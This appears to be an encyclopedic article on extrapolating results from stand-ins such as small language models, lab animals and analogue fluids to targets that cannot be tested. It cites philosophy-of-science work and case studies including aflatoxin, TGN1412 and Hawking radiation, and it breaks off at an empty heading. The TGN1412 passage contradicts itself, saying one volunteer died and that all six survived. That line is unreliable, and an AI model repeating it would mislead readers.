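# Extrapolating test results from small or prototype systems to a final system that cannot yet be tested

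## Why a system may have to be judged by tests on another

Engineers, scientists and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often have to use tests of one system to judge another that they cannot test. Suppose a company builds language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It has trained a model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and found that adding mathematical text to the training data improved the model's answers to mathematics questions. It must now decide whether to train a model with 100 billion parameters on the same mixture. The large model does not exist yet, and training it to find out would spend the money the company is deciding whether to spend. According to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026), developers of leading language models are usually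 in this position, because training such a model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors and so can be done only once.

The small model in this case is the stand-in, the system the company tests. The large one is the target, the system the conclusion is about. Extrapolation means carrying a result found in the stand-in over to the target. Machine-learning researchers usually call the stand-in a proxy, biologists call it a model, and some philosophers of physics call it a source system.

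Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, divides this kind of inference into four parts: a result from the stand-in, a conclusion about the target, assumptions about how the two are alike and how they differ, and the background knowledge and further evidence that support those assumptions. The company's result is fairly secure because it can repeat the experiment on small models, but its assumptions about the large model are weaker.

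In the AI cases, training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. It is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so a model with 100 times the parameters and 100 times the text needs about 10,000 times the compute. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on a very large body of general text, and pretraining loss is the model's average error at predicting text (lower is better). A checkpoint is a version of the model saved at some point in its training. Fine-tuning is further, shorter training of an existing model on selected material, such as to make it follow instructions. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. Deployment is the release of a model for actual use. A stand-in can be small in more than one way. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data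 Curation?* (2025) distinguishes trial runs with fewer parameters from trial runs that train the full-sized model on less text.

### Relevant and sufficient similarity

Every stand-in differs from its target in some ways, many of them harmless. Reiss (2017), in *Against External Validity*, counts a difference as important if it concerns a feature responsible for the causal relation in question. A compound's toxicity depends on the digestive system, so when toxicologists extrapolate from rats to humans, differences in digestion matter, while differences in fur presumably do not.

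A stand-in is relevantly similar to the final system if the two are alike in the features that produce the result. It is sufficiently similar if the remaining differences would not change the conclusion or the decision based on it. A stand-in can be relevantly similar without being sufficiently similar. Suppose the company will pay for the mathematical text only if it raises the large model's score by at least 5 percentage points, and the small model gained 8 points. Both models have the same design, training material and training procedure, and the added text helps both by giving practice on worked solutions. But the large model would learn most of that mathematics from the rest of its training data anyway. It would gain only 2 points, so the company would be wrong to buy the text even though it helps.

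How similar two systems must be for a result to carry over from one to the other depends on the question. Khosrowi gives the example of a cause whose effect grows in proportion to it in one population and with its square in another. The finding that more of the cause brings more of the effect carries over, but a finding about how much more does not, because doubling the cause doubles the effect in the first population and quadruples it in the second. Less similarity is needed when the effect is very large. Reiss gives the example of parachutes, whose benefit is so large that differences in how fragile people's bones are hardly matter.

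### Why the target is out of reach

The simplest obstacle to testing the final system is that it does not exist yet. Its designers may still know a good deal about it, as a company does when it has already chosen a model's size and training data. When even the design is unknown, investigators cannot list the differences between the system they test and the final one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that current evaluations rely on the text inputs and outputs of language models, while the architecture of future general-purpose systems remains uncertain.

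Testing the target can also be too dangerous, even when the target exists in abundance. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats. A trial that exposed people to them would be the best way to find out whether they do the same in humans, but it would obviously be unethical, as Trott observes in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Investigators do have some evidence from humans, because people exposed to aflatoxins in ordinary life have fallen ill more often, but that correlation could have another cause. AI evaluators face the same obstacle, and one response is to use a proxy scenario, which *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a test that replaces the real situation with safer or more tractable conditions while keeping the features "believed to be relevant". The value of such a test depends heavily on whether that belief is correct.

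When the obstacle is cost, spending more can narrow the gap between the system tested and the final one. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) considers, among other cases, a model of 1 billion parameters as a guide to one of 32 billion, so that developers can estimate the return on a large training run before they commit to it. A developer with more money could also test a model of 10 billion. A system may present more than one obstacle. The company's large model is both unbuilt and expensive, and a model that might help someone make a weapon could be dangerous to test as well.

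### Targets that become testable and targets that never do

If the company goes ahead, it can test the large model directly and compare the real gain with the forecast. Khosrowi holds that a successful extrapolation must be accurate, but that, unlike his other conditions, nobody can establish this until afterwards. When targets become testable later, developers can therefore build a record of how accurate a method's forecasts have been. If forecasts from small models are repeatedly wrong, developers have reason to stop relying on such forecasts.

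Other targets will never be open to direct test. Evans and Thébault (2019), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, describe experiments in which physicists recreate the pressures and temperatures of a planet's core by laser-heating iron in a diamond-anvil cell, which squeezes a small sample between two diamonds. Nobody can experiment on the Earth's core, but seismic waves that pass through it carry some information to the surface. Evans and Thébault distinguish such targets, which people can observe but not manipulate, from targets that send out no usable signal. Some of the latter, such as the inside of a black hole, are inaccessible in principle on current physics. Others are inaccessible only in practice, and a better instrument may one day make them accessible.

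Scholars disagree about whether anyone can gain knowledge of a wholly inaccessible target. Evans and Thébault hold that scientists can, if several independent kinds of reasoning support the step from stand-in to target. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) argues that they cannot, because without access to the target they cannot confirm that it and the stand-in are the same kind of system.

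Even when a target later becomes testable, checking the forecast has limits. The check comes after the decision, so the company learns whether its assumption held only by spending the money, and testing a dangerous system may itself do the harm. A good record also covers only past targets. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains this difficulty with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are "grue", a made-up predicate that covers green things examined before some future date and blue things first examined after it. The hypotheses agree on every past observation but disagree about emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, ten successful forecasts fit both the claim that small models predict large ones and the claim that they do so only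 up to the largest size yet built. Reasons for preferring the broader claim must come from something other than the number of successes.

### External and construct validity

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the system and conditions tested. Internal validity, by contrast, concerns whether the experiment identified a real cause and effect in the tested system. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, points out that a standard definition of external validity in the social sciences combines two different inferences, one from a sample to the larger population it came from and the other from one population to a different population. Careful sampling helps with the first inference but does little for the second, which is the one the company has to make, because no sample of small models contains a large one.

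König and colleagues give the idea a formula for AI. Let ψ be the training recipe of the target (its architecture, data and everything else that its developers control) and ψ′ the recipe of the stand-in. Let *a* be a change to the recipe, *y* an outcome, and τ the average difference that the change makes to the outcome. The stand-in is externally valid for that change and that outcome if

τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) = τ(*a*, *y*; ψ′).

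In the company's case, *a* is the added mathematical text and *y* is the test score. The left-hand side is 2 points and the right-hand side is 8, so the equation fails. Most decisions do not need strict equality, though. A true gain of 7 points would also have broken the equation, but the company would still have been right to buy the text. The formula shows that external validity belongs to a particular inference, so the same small model may predict the effect of one change well and that of another poorly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) accordingly advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, not about AI in general.

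Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Either the task or the metric may not represent the phenomenon well. Bean and colleagues give the example of a competition that bans calculators and therefore uses problems with convenient numbers. A high score on those problems would not predict success with larger numbers. Of the 445 benchmark articles they reviewed, 53.4 per cent offered evidence of construct validity.

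A test can lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure, even when it uses the target system itself. König and colleagues discuss the example of measuring how much private text a model leaks after pretraining. Pretraining a model again with and without the text would be too expensive, so researchers often fine-tune the finished model on the text, passing over it several times. Repetition increases leakage, while a model tends to quickly forget text it saw only once, early in pretraining. Fine-tuning therefore tends to overestimate how much of the text the model would leak after pretraining.

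The overall argument can also fail even when each study has both kinds of validity. Reynolds is concerned with studies that share only a word. One study may show that a model answers questions about legal texts it is given, and another that lawyers catch most errors in a particular firm's memos. Both are about "legal work", but neither starts from the other's result, so together they do not show that the model is safe to use in a law firm.

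### The extrapolator's circle

Testing the stand-in more often cannot provide evidence of external validity. König and colleagues state that experiments on small models alone cannot show whether their results hold at larger scale, and that someone has to run the larger experiment. But the investigator cannot run that experiment. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Critics of animal experiments had raised a version of it before him.

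1. An extrapolation is justified only if the investigator has grounds for believing that stand-in and target are sufficiently similar in the features that produce the result.
2. The investigator can get those grounds only by learning how these features work in the target.
3. An investigator who has learned that much about the target can answer the question from the target alone, and the stand-in is superfluous.
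4. Therefore every extrapolation is either unjustified or superfluous.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks that some extrapolations succeed must reject or weaken at least one premise. Khosrowi doubts that the matter is all or nothing, because other evidence can replace the stand-in to varying degrees, and he prefers to call the problem a bind. If the company trained a 50-billion-parameter model to check whether the 1-billion model was a good guide, the small model's result would still add a little evidence. The problem is a danger in practice. In an earlier paper, *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi argues that several strategies from econometrics require so much knowledge of the target population that this knowledge would answer the question without the original experiment.

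The most direct challenge to premise 1, the demand for grounds, is the approach Steel calls simple induction, in which investigators assume that a result carries over unless they have a reason to think otherwise. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, because people who know little about the target also know little about how it differs from the system tested. A milder challenge is to require less than similarity. Developers who fit a trend to models of several sizes (a scaling law) need the target only to continue the trend, not to behave like any of those models. Researchers who build an AI model with a deliberate fault (a model organism) often aim for a modest conclusion, such as that the fault can arise at all, which can hold even if the model differs more from the target.

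Several other methods challenge premise 2, that the grounds must come from studying the target at work. An argument from theory draws them from general laws that cover both systems. Engineers who match physical ratios between a scale model and a full-size ship or aircraft also rely on known laws, together with dimensions and speeds from the design. An audit of design differences uses the same kind of advance knowledge and adds an allowance for differences that the auditors missed. Developers who test a new AI model with the help of earlier versions and past conversations rely on observations of previous releases in use.

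Steel answers by disputing premise 3. He holds that an investigator can learn enough about the target to trust the stand-in by comparing the two only at the steps of the causal process where they are likely to differ. The investigator can do this while still knowing too little about the target to do without the stand-in.

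## Comparing the causal steps in the stand-in and the target

Aflatoxins are poisons that some moulds produce on peanuts and grain. They cause liver cancer in rats, but experiments on mice did not find the same effect. A toxicologist who wants to know whether aflatoxins cause cancer in humans therefore needs a reason to trust one animal over the other as a stand-in. Steel's method, comparative process tracing, is meant to supply that reason by comparing selected steps in the causal process.

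### Simple induction

Steel offers the method as a replacement for simple induction, the rule that a result carries over unless there is a known reason it should not. This rule leads to a contradiction with aflatoxins, because the rat result implies humans are at risk and the mouse result implies they are not.

The case also illustrates the objection that the rule lets people conclude more when they know less. Suppose one toxicologist knows nothing about how a mouse's liver processes aflatoxin, while a colleague has learned that the liver destroys its harmful form. The first has no reason to doubt the mouse result, so the rule lets her conclude that aflatoxin is safe for humans, but it does not let her colleague conclude this. Trott adds that people who know nothing about either system have no better reason to presume that the two are alike than that they differ. The rule also does not help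 once somebody has found a difference, since it cannot distinguish a difference that does not affect the result from one that reverses it.

A rule that permits extrapolation unless there is a reason against it must specify how strong that reason has to be. Reiss points out that if any difference is enough, the rule permits nothing, because a stand-in always differs from its target somehow. Requiring a compelling reason would permit many bad inferences. Toxicologists rarely have a compelling reason to think that a compound that poisons one species will spare humans, yet species vary widely in what poisons them. The philosopher Francesco Guala once took the opposite approach and demanded that the stand-in be like the target in every relevant respect, but no animal would meet that demand.

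*Models and mechanisms* proposes comparative process tracing for animal experiments. It requires any better account of extrapolation to avoid the extrapolator's circle and to explain how an inference can be justified when the animal and the human differ in ways that affect the result.

### How comparative process tracing works

The investigator begins by working out the chain of causes in the stand-in, which is open to experiment. Khosrowi writes a simplified chain for aflatoxin as

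C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y,

where C is exposure, Y is cancer, and the letters between them are stages in the body's handling of the poison. The investigator then asks at which stages the two species are likely to differ in a way that would change the result. Suppose these are Z and E. Examining every stage in humans would answer the question without the rats. But a break early in the chain shows up later. If humans lacked the link from A to Z, exposure would make no difference to Z, B or E. The investigator can therefore go straight to E, provided that E is a bottleneck, meaning that exposure can affect cancer only through it. If exposure changes E in humans as it does in rats, the earlier links are either alike or different in ways that do no harm to the inference.

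The investigator has not observed the link from E to Y in humans and still has to infer it from the rats. Steel therefore recommends comparing the two species as close to the outcome as possible.

Investigators need background knowledge to choose which stages to compare. Steel focuses on metabolism because how a body processes a compound often determines whether it causes cancer. Investigators can also compare several animals to learn where species tend to differ. If they overlook a difference that lies after the stage they check, or on a separate causal path, the comparison will not reveal their mistake.

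Steel states the logic as a theorem, which Russo summarises. It assumes disruption, meaning that if a cause has no effect in some group, something in that group blocks every path from the cause to the effect. Suppose X raises the frequency of Y in the stand-in, and no path from X to Y works against another. Then X also raises the frequency of Y in the target population if and only if at least some of its members have an unblocked mechanism. This conclusion is modest, because aflatoxin would count as a cause of cancer in humans even if only one person in a thousand had an unblocked mechanism, and the theorem cannot be used to estimate how many people would fall ill. Russo adds that different mechanisms can produce the same statistical pattern, so a correct conclusion about the effect does not establish that the mechanism is the same in the stand-in and the target.

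### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and humans

Liver cancer is common where food contains a lot of aflatoxin, but so is hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. The association with aflatoxin persisted when epidemiologists accounted for hepatitis B, but they still could not rule out every other explanation.

Aflatoxin B1, the most potent of these poisons, has to be activated before it can damage DNA, whatever the species, according to Massey, Stewart and colleagues (1995) in *Biochemical and Molecular Aspects of Mammalian Susceptibility to Aflatoxin B1 Carcinogenicity*. In phase I of metabolism, enzymes, mainly of the cytochrome P450 family, turn it into an epoxide, a highly reactive molecule. In phase II, other enzymes make the epoxide harmless by attaching a second molecule to it, such as glutathione. Epoxide that escapes phase II can bind to guanine, one of the four bases of DNA, and form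 a DNA adduct, a foreign molecule fixed to the DNA. Cells with these adducts have unusually many mutations in which an adenine–thymine pair replaces a guanine–cytosine pair. If such a mutation activates an oncogene, a gene that can drive uncontrolled growth, a tumour may follow.

Phase I is similar in all three species, though faster in mice. A toxicologist who compared only that step would have expected mice to be at greater risk than rats. The difference lies in phase II, where mice dispose of the epoxide extremely effectively, while rats and humans do not.

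At later steps in the causal chain, the human evidence again resembled the evidence from rats. The characteristic mutations appeared in living rats and in several kinds of cultured cells, including human cells. In rats given aflatoxin, activated oncogenes carried these mutations, which were absent in untreated rats. The amount of adducts in cultured human cells was closer to that in rats than to that in mice. Massey and colleagues report that after a fatal poisoning in Southeast Asia, investigators found adducts in human lung tissue that matched those in exposed rats. Steel concludes that rats were a better guide to humans than mice were.

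Rats had fewer adducts than human cells did, so Trott suggests treating the effect in rats as a lower bound on the effect in humans. He notes a weakness in this comparison, which is that the human cells were cultured while the rats were alive, so culturing may explain some of the difference. The bound also depends on the steps after adducts form. If human cells repaired the damage better than rat cells do, humans could have more adducts without getting more cancer.

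The conclusion that the mouse is a poor stand-in for humans applies to the liver. Massey and colleagues cite experiments in which mice of laboratory strain A developed many lung tumours after receiving aflatoxin B1 by mouth or by injection. Even within the human liver, the important step may depend on the dose. Some studies found that the enzyme CYP1A2 carries out most of the activation at the low concentrations typical of food. Others pointed to CYP3A4, which binds the poison less readily but may be more plentiful. A high-dose experiment could therefore measure a different step from the one that matters to people who eat contaminated grain.

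### TGN1412

Investigators can also find that a step is alike in both species and still be badly wrong. TGN1412 is an antibody that activates T cells, a type of white blood cell, by binding to a receptor on their surface called CD28. T cells normally need other signals as well, but TGN1412 activates them without those signals. Its developers hoped to use it against autoimmune disease and cancer, and tested it on two macaque species, cynomolgus and rhesus monkeys. They considered these animals valid models because the outer part of CD28, where signalling molecules bind, has the same sequence in monkeys and humans, according to *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*.

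In the first human trial, in 2006, six volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose at which the monkeys had shown no harm. All six suffered a cytokine storm and became critically ill. Cytokines are signalling molecules that activate immune cells, which then release more cytokines. In a storm, this loop runs out of control and damages the organs. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* reports that one volunteer died, but all six survived.

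In 2010 Eastwood and colleagues proposed that the storm came from a type of memory T cell that carries the CD28 receptor in humans but not in macaques. If so, the antibody could not have activated those cells in the monkeys at any dose, and dividing the monkeys' dose by 500 gave much less protection than it seemed to.

The developers had compared the first step of the chain, the antibody binding to its receptor, and found it alike in monkeys and humans. But the species differed in which cells carried the receptor, and therefore in what happened after binding. The monkeys had shown no harm, so there was no chain from drug to harm to trace, even for investigators following Steel's recommendation to check a late step, such as the release of cytokines. Steel's theorem lets investigators extrapolate the finding that a cause has an effect. To extrapolate a finding of safety, they would also have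 to show that humans have no additional path to harm, which they cannot do by observing steps in the monkeys.

*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* recommends testing in several species that differ from one another as well as from humans. A result found in all of them is unlikely to depend on the peculiarities of any one, and if one species gives a different result, explaining the difference may reveal a causal path that humans also have. Testing more species would have helped with TGN1412 only if one of them had carried CD28 on the relevant cells.

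Regulators changed how developers choose the first human dose. Developers had usually taken the highest dose that caused animals no observed harm, converted it to a human equivalent and divided by a safety factor. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency issued a guideline that added a second method for high-risk medicines, based on the minimal anticipated biological effect level. This is the lowest dose that investigators expect to have any biological effect in humans. They estimate it from all the available evidence, including how strongly the drug binds to human receptors and what it does to human cells in the laboratory. If the two methods give different doses, the guideline recommends the lower one unless the developer can justify another. The newer method relies less on animals and more on human receptors and cells, which are parts of the target, although cells in a dish are still a stand-in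 for cells in a body.

### How much knowledge of the target the method needs

In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and had already developed cancer. The open question was whether aflatoxin had caused those cancers, instead of or in addition to hepatitis B. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. He argues that comparative process tracing is much less useful for predictive extrapolation, which concerns something that has never happened in the target, such as a policy that a government is thinking of copying from elsewhere.

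His example is the free distribution of insecticide-treated bed nets. Suppose a trial in one population has shown that it reduces malaria. Distribution reduces infections only if people install the nets properly, and this step is likely to differ between populations, because people in some places may use the nets for fishing. Before any nets arrive in a new population, the number distributed and the number installed are both zero, so no statistics from that population can show how one depends on the other. A trial distribution there would supply the missing figures, but it would also show whether distribution reduces malaria in that population, which would make the first population's result unnecessary.

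Khosrowi suggests some ways round this. Investigators could catch mosquitoes in the new region and test whether the insecticide kills them, much as toxicologists tested human cells. They could also ask residents how they would use the nets, though people may misjudge their own behaviour or say whatever they think will get them free nets. But interviews alone would not reveal the effect on malaria, so the first trial would still be needed.

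An intervention can also change the causal chain itself, so that an account that was correct beforehand is wrong afterwards. Steel takes an example from the anthropologist James Scott, in which an irrigation project allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Villagers of every class gained at first. But landowners now had to harvest quickly between crops, so they began renting machines instead of hiring labourers, who lost wages.

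Predictions of size need more knowledge still. Let X be a reduction in class size, Y the pupils' test scores and W the quality of their teachers. In Khosrowi's simplified model, the effect of reducing class size by one unit is

ΔY/ΔX = β + γW,

where β is the part of the effect that does not depend on teachers and γ is the amount that each unit of teacher quality adds. If β is 2 and γ is 1, a school system with teacher quality 3 gains 5 points. An analyst would predict a gain of 3 points where teacher quality is 1. If γ is actually −1 in the second system, the gain is only 1 point. Comparing the steps may show that class size affects scores in both places, but it does not show that β and γ are the same.

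This is partly why Khosrowi prefers to speak of an extrapolator's bind. On his account, an extrapolation succeeds if its conclusion answers the question, has adequate support, is accurate enough and still depends sufficiently on the stand-in's result. That result can change either the conclusion itself or how much confidence it deserves. A more precise conclusion usually takes more evidence about the target, which leaves less for the stand-in to contribute. If the rats had stayed healthy, the human correlation and the mutations in human cells would probably still have suggested that aflatoxin was dangerous, though with less certainty, so the rats mainly added confidence. Someone who has to decide whether to restrict contaminated grain can still rely on a conclusion that is accurate and well supported, even if the stand-in was superfluous and the experiment on it was wasted.

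### Early research and the choice of starting point

The method requires researchers to already understand the causal chain in the stand-in. Baetu (2016), in *The 'Big Picture'*, objects that researchers early in a project often lack this understanding. He adds that textbook accounts of a biological process combine results from many experimental systems, so a single account rests on many extrapolations.

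The discovery of statins, which lower cholesterol, shows how hard it can be to know in advance which causal step to compare. In 1972 Akira Endo and his colleagues at the Japanese company Sankyo isolated the first statin, compactin, which blocks an enzyme that the body needs to make cholesterol. It worked in mammalian cell cultures but had almost no effect on the cholesterol in rats' blood, and Sankyo effectively dropped it. Endo kept studying how it worked and found that the rat's liver responds by making more of the blocked enzyme, which cancels the drug's effect. Compactin then proved effective in dogs and monkeys. Although rats are a good model for aflatoxin, researchers learned which step to compare for compactin only after the rat tests had given a misleading result.

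Baetu answers that researchers treat extrapolated results as partly justified hypotheses and keep testing them. This describes drug development well, because trials on people eventually follow. It helps less when the target will remain untestable, or when the next test itself causes harm, as it did with TGN1412.

Reiss thinks that investigators should start with a hypothesis about the target, rather than a result from a stand-in, and ask what evidence would establish it. He doubts that studying a stand-in first is often worthwhile. Suppose the best direct study of humans would make a hypothesis 70 per cent probable, and the step from animals to humans is 85 per cent reliable. The animal study must then be more than about 82 per cent reliable to do better, since 0.82 × 0.85 is about 0.70. This calculation treats the two routes as alternatives, but investigators can use both, as they did with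 aflatoxin. Reiss also considers comparative process tracing too demanding, because biologists often work out a mechanism long after they have accepted that the cause has its effect.

Reiss does leave a role for animal studies. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) observes that every known human carcinogen that has been adequately studied in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. If a compound causes cancer in humans, investigators should therefore expect a positive animal result. Such a result supports the hypothesis that the compound is a human carcinogen, even if nobody has shown that the animal resembles a human. The support is weak, because a compound that harms some animal may still be harmless to people.

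Investigators can also use animal results to decide what to look for in people. Vinyl chloride caused angiosarcoma of the liver, an extremely rare cancer, in rats and mice. Doctors later found the same cancer in people exposed to the chemical, and few other causes could have explained the association.

Comparing mechanisms also matters in regulation. Under the IARC rules that Reiss quotes, a compound may in some cases be classified as probably carcinogenic to humans despite inadequate human evidence, if there is sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence that the mechanism also operates in humans.

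### Targets that do not exist yet

When the target is unbuilt, nobody can change the start of its causal chain and see whether a late step changes too. The investigator needs to understand the stand-in's chain in enough detail to identify which features of the target's design each step depends on. The investigator may already be able to inspect some of those features and separately test some existing components, like the mosquitoes in the bed-net example. These tests will not show how the components interact in the finished system.

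Unlike toxicologists, designers can build the target to resemble the stand-in. In 1993 and 1994, the United States Federal Communications Commission was designing auctions for broadcasting licences, but the rules were too complex for theorists to predict how bidders would behave. Experimenters tried several sets of rules in the laboratory, and the commission adopted the set that worked best. The real auction in 1994 turned out as expected. Reiss, following Guala, calls this external validity by engineering. He notes that it works only to the extent that designers can reproduce the conditions of the experiment, and that the differences they cannot remove may still matter.

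A company that plans to scale up a language model can keep the small model's design and training procedure, but the size will differ. The company can check how many worked mathematical solutions the large model's training data already contain, and if there are many, buying more might add little. But it cannot yet observe how much a model 100 times larger will learn from those solutions. To estimate that, it needs either a theory of what changes with size or measurements from models of several sizes.

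## Arguing from theory that the differences do not matter

A theory can sometimes show that a difference between two systems has no effect on the result. A pendulum and an electrical circuit with a coil and a capacitor look nothing alike, but both obey the equation of a simple oscillator, so an engineer who has studied resonance in one can expect it in the other. The engineer can also test both systems to check. When nobody can examine the target, the conclusion depends much more on the theory. Some physicists and philosophers have relied on theory in this way to draw conclusions about black holes from experiments on clouds of ultracold gas.

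### Hawking radiation

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that nothing can get out, including light. Its boundary is the event horizon. In 1975 Stephen Hawking published a calculation that black holes should nevertheless give off faint heat. In a common simplified picture, pairs of particles constantly appear in empty space and vanish again. If a pair forms at the horizon, one particle may fall in while the other escapes, and the escaping particles make up the radiation. Its temperature is

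T = ħκ/2π,

where κ is the strength of gravity at the horizon and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, in units that set the other constants to 1. Heavier black holes have weaker gravity at the horizon and are therefore colder.

Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, estimates that the radiation from a black hole with the Sun's mass is roughly a hundred million times colder than the microwave background, which fills the sky with radiation left over from the early universe. He compares detecting it to seeing the heat of an ice cube against an exploding nuclear bomb. A very small black hole would be hotter, but astronomers have not found one.

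The calculation itself is also open to doubt. Light stretches to longer wavelengths as it climbs away from a black hole. If physicists trace the radiation back towards the horizon, its wavelength shrinks below the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, where they expect current theories to fail. Hawking's calculation is semi-classical, meaning that it applies quantum theory to the particles but not to gravity, and the worry that it may not hold at such wavelengths is called the trans-Planckian problem. *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation* (Gryb, Palacios and Thébault, 2018) quotes William Unruh's estimate that, on Hawking's calculation, radiation leaving one second after a black hole of the Sun's mass forms would have started with e^100,000 times the energy of the whole universe.

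### Sound in a flowing fluid

In 1981 Unruh proposed studying sound instead. Suppose water drains from a bath so fast that, near the drain, it moves faster than sound travels through it. Sound made in that region cannot get back upstream, so the region's edge acts as a horizon for sound. Physicists call such a system a dumb hole, where "dumb" means mute.

The likeness extends to the equations. Sound waves in a smoothly flowing fluid obey a wave equation of the same form as the one for a simple quantum field around a black hole. The term that fixes the position of the horizon is

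c² − v² in the fluid, and c² − 2GM/r around the black hole.

In the fluid, c is the speed of sound and v is the speed of the flow. For the black hole, c is the speed of light, G is the gravitational constant, M is the black hole's mass and r is the distance from its centre. Both terms reach zero at the horizon. With a suitable density and flow, v² varies with distance as 2GM/r does, and the two equations match. Unruh could then repeat Hawking's calculation with sound in place of light. He found that the fluid's horizon should emit phonons, the quantum units of sound, at a temperature proportional to how steeply the flow speed changes there.

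The fluid also has a version of the trans-Planckian problem. The equations treat the fluid as continuous, but it consists of atoms, and no sound wave can be much shorter than the distance between them. If the phonons still appear, the equations' failure at short wavelengths does not prevent the effect, at least in that fluid.

In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer, at the Technion in Israel, reported the effect in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms act together as one quantum fluid. He swept a sharp step in energy along a condensate of rubidium atoms, so that the gas flowed slower than sound on one side of the step and faster on the other. Unlike a black hole, a dumb hole can be observed on both sides of its horizon. Steinhauer looked for the radiation indirectly, by measuring how the density on one side varied with the density on the other, and combined 4,600 runs made over six days.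 From these correlations he inferred that the escaping phonons were entangled with partners beyond the horizon, that is, linked more closely than non-quantum waves could be. Earlier experiments in water tanks had shown only stimulated radiation, which incoming waves set off, whereas a black hole would have to radiate spontaneously.

### From the gas to the black hole

Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017 that such experiments can provide evidence about black holes.

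1. The fluid equations describe the laboratory gas well enough under the conditions of the experiment.
2. Hawking's equations describe black holes well enough under the conditions in question.
3. The two sets of equations have the same form.
4. The effect does not depend on the microscopic make-up of either system.
5. The laboratory gas shows the effect.
6. So black holes probably show it too.

What physicists call universality arguments support step 4. These arguments have worked well for phase transitions, such as when a heated magnet loses its magnetism. Near such a transition, materials with very different atoms follow the same mathematical pattern, and theory explains why the atomic details do not affect this pattern.

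For Hawking radiation, Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg relied mainly on a calculation that Unruh and Ralf Schützhold published in 2005. Unknown microscopic structure would change how a wave's frequency depends on its wavelength. Unruh and Schützhold tried a wide range of such changes in the equations and found that, to a first approximation, the radiation stayed the same, because the horizon itself makes the dominant contribution. Their result holds only if, among other conditions, there is a preferred frame of reference that falls freely into the black hole, the shortest waves start in their lowest energy state, and those waves adjust much faster than their surroundings change.

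Thébault treats universality arguments as a form of external validation, which gives reasons to treat the experimental system as a guide to a wider class of systems. Steinhauer's repeated runs support his conclusion about the gas he used. Ordinary assumptions about condensates extend that conclusion to other condensates with sonic horizons, including ones nobody has made, but not to black holes. Thébault holds that without a further argument, the experiment confirms nothing about black holes. If the universality argument is sound, the experiment provides the same type of evidence as a conventional experiment, though perhaps much weaker. He advised treating this kind of validation "rather sceptically for the time being", and expected confidence to grow if the effect appeared in many different media.

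### The circularity objection

In *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich object to step 2. Nobody has tested Hawking's equations on a black hole under the relevant conditions, and no accepted theory of quantum gravity supports them. Physicists wanted to detect the radiation partly to find out whether Hawking's way of combining quantum theory with gravity is right. If they assume it is, the radiation follows from the equations and the gas experiment is unnecessary.

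Crowther and colleagues distinguish the claim that anything the current theory correctly describes will radiate from the claim that actual black holes radiate. They hold that laboratory experiments can support only the first. *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023) similarly distinguishes analogue computation, in which researchers use one physical system to learn about a mathematical model, from analogue emulation, in which they use it to learn about another physical system. In these terms, the objection is that experiments on dumb holes can serve as analogue computation but not as analogue emulation.

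They also question the 2005 calculation because its preferred frame of reference conflicts with Lorentz invariance, the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion. Experiments have made violations of this principle unlikely. A different universality argument might avoid this problem, but it would still need step 2.

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg, with Stephan Hartmann, also put their argument in terms of probability. Let M be the claim that Hawking's model describes black holes correctly, and X the claim that microscopic details do not affect the radiation in either kind of system. The laboratory results bear on M only through X, so

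P(M) = P(M | X) P(X) + P(M | not X) (1 − P(X)),

where P(M | X) is the probability of M if X is true. Suppose, for illustration, that this is 0.7, and that M has a probability of 0.2 if X is false. If experiments raise P(X) from 0.5 to 0.9, P(M) rises from 0.45 to 0.65. It can never rise above 0.7, however many experiments succeed, because some of the doubts about Hawking's model have nothing to do with microscopic details.

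Crowther and colleagues reply that this calculation assumes a link between X and black holes, which is the point in dispute. Someone who puts P(M) at 0.2 whether or not X is true will keep it there after any number of laboratory results. They compare this to someone who doubts that the population of China, organised to work like a brain, would be conscious. That person will learn nothing relevant by observing thousands of conscious humans. But they accept that anyone who grants the link between X and black holes may become somewhat more confident in Hawking radiation.

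The starting value of P(X) also matters, and Dardashti and his colleagues assume that it is above one half. Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, argue that the 2005 calculation does not justify that assumption, because it shows only that the effect survives if the calculation's conditions hold. Unruh and Schützhold themselves called it "an open empirical question" whether those conditions hold for black holes, and knew of counterexamples that did not look artificial. If P(X) starts at 0.01, results as strong as before raise it only to about 0.08 and raise P(M) from 0.205 to about 0.24.

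### Planetary cores and stars

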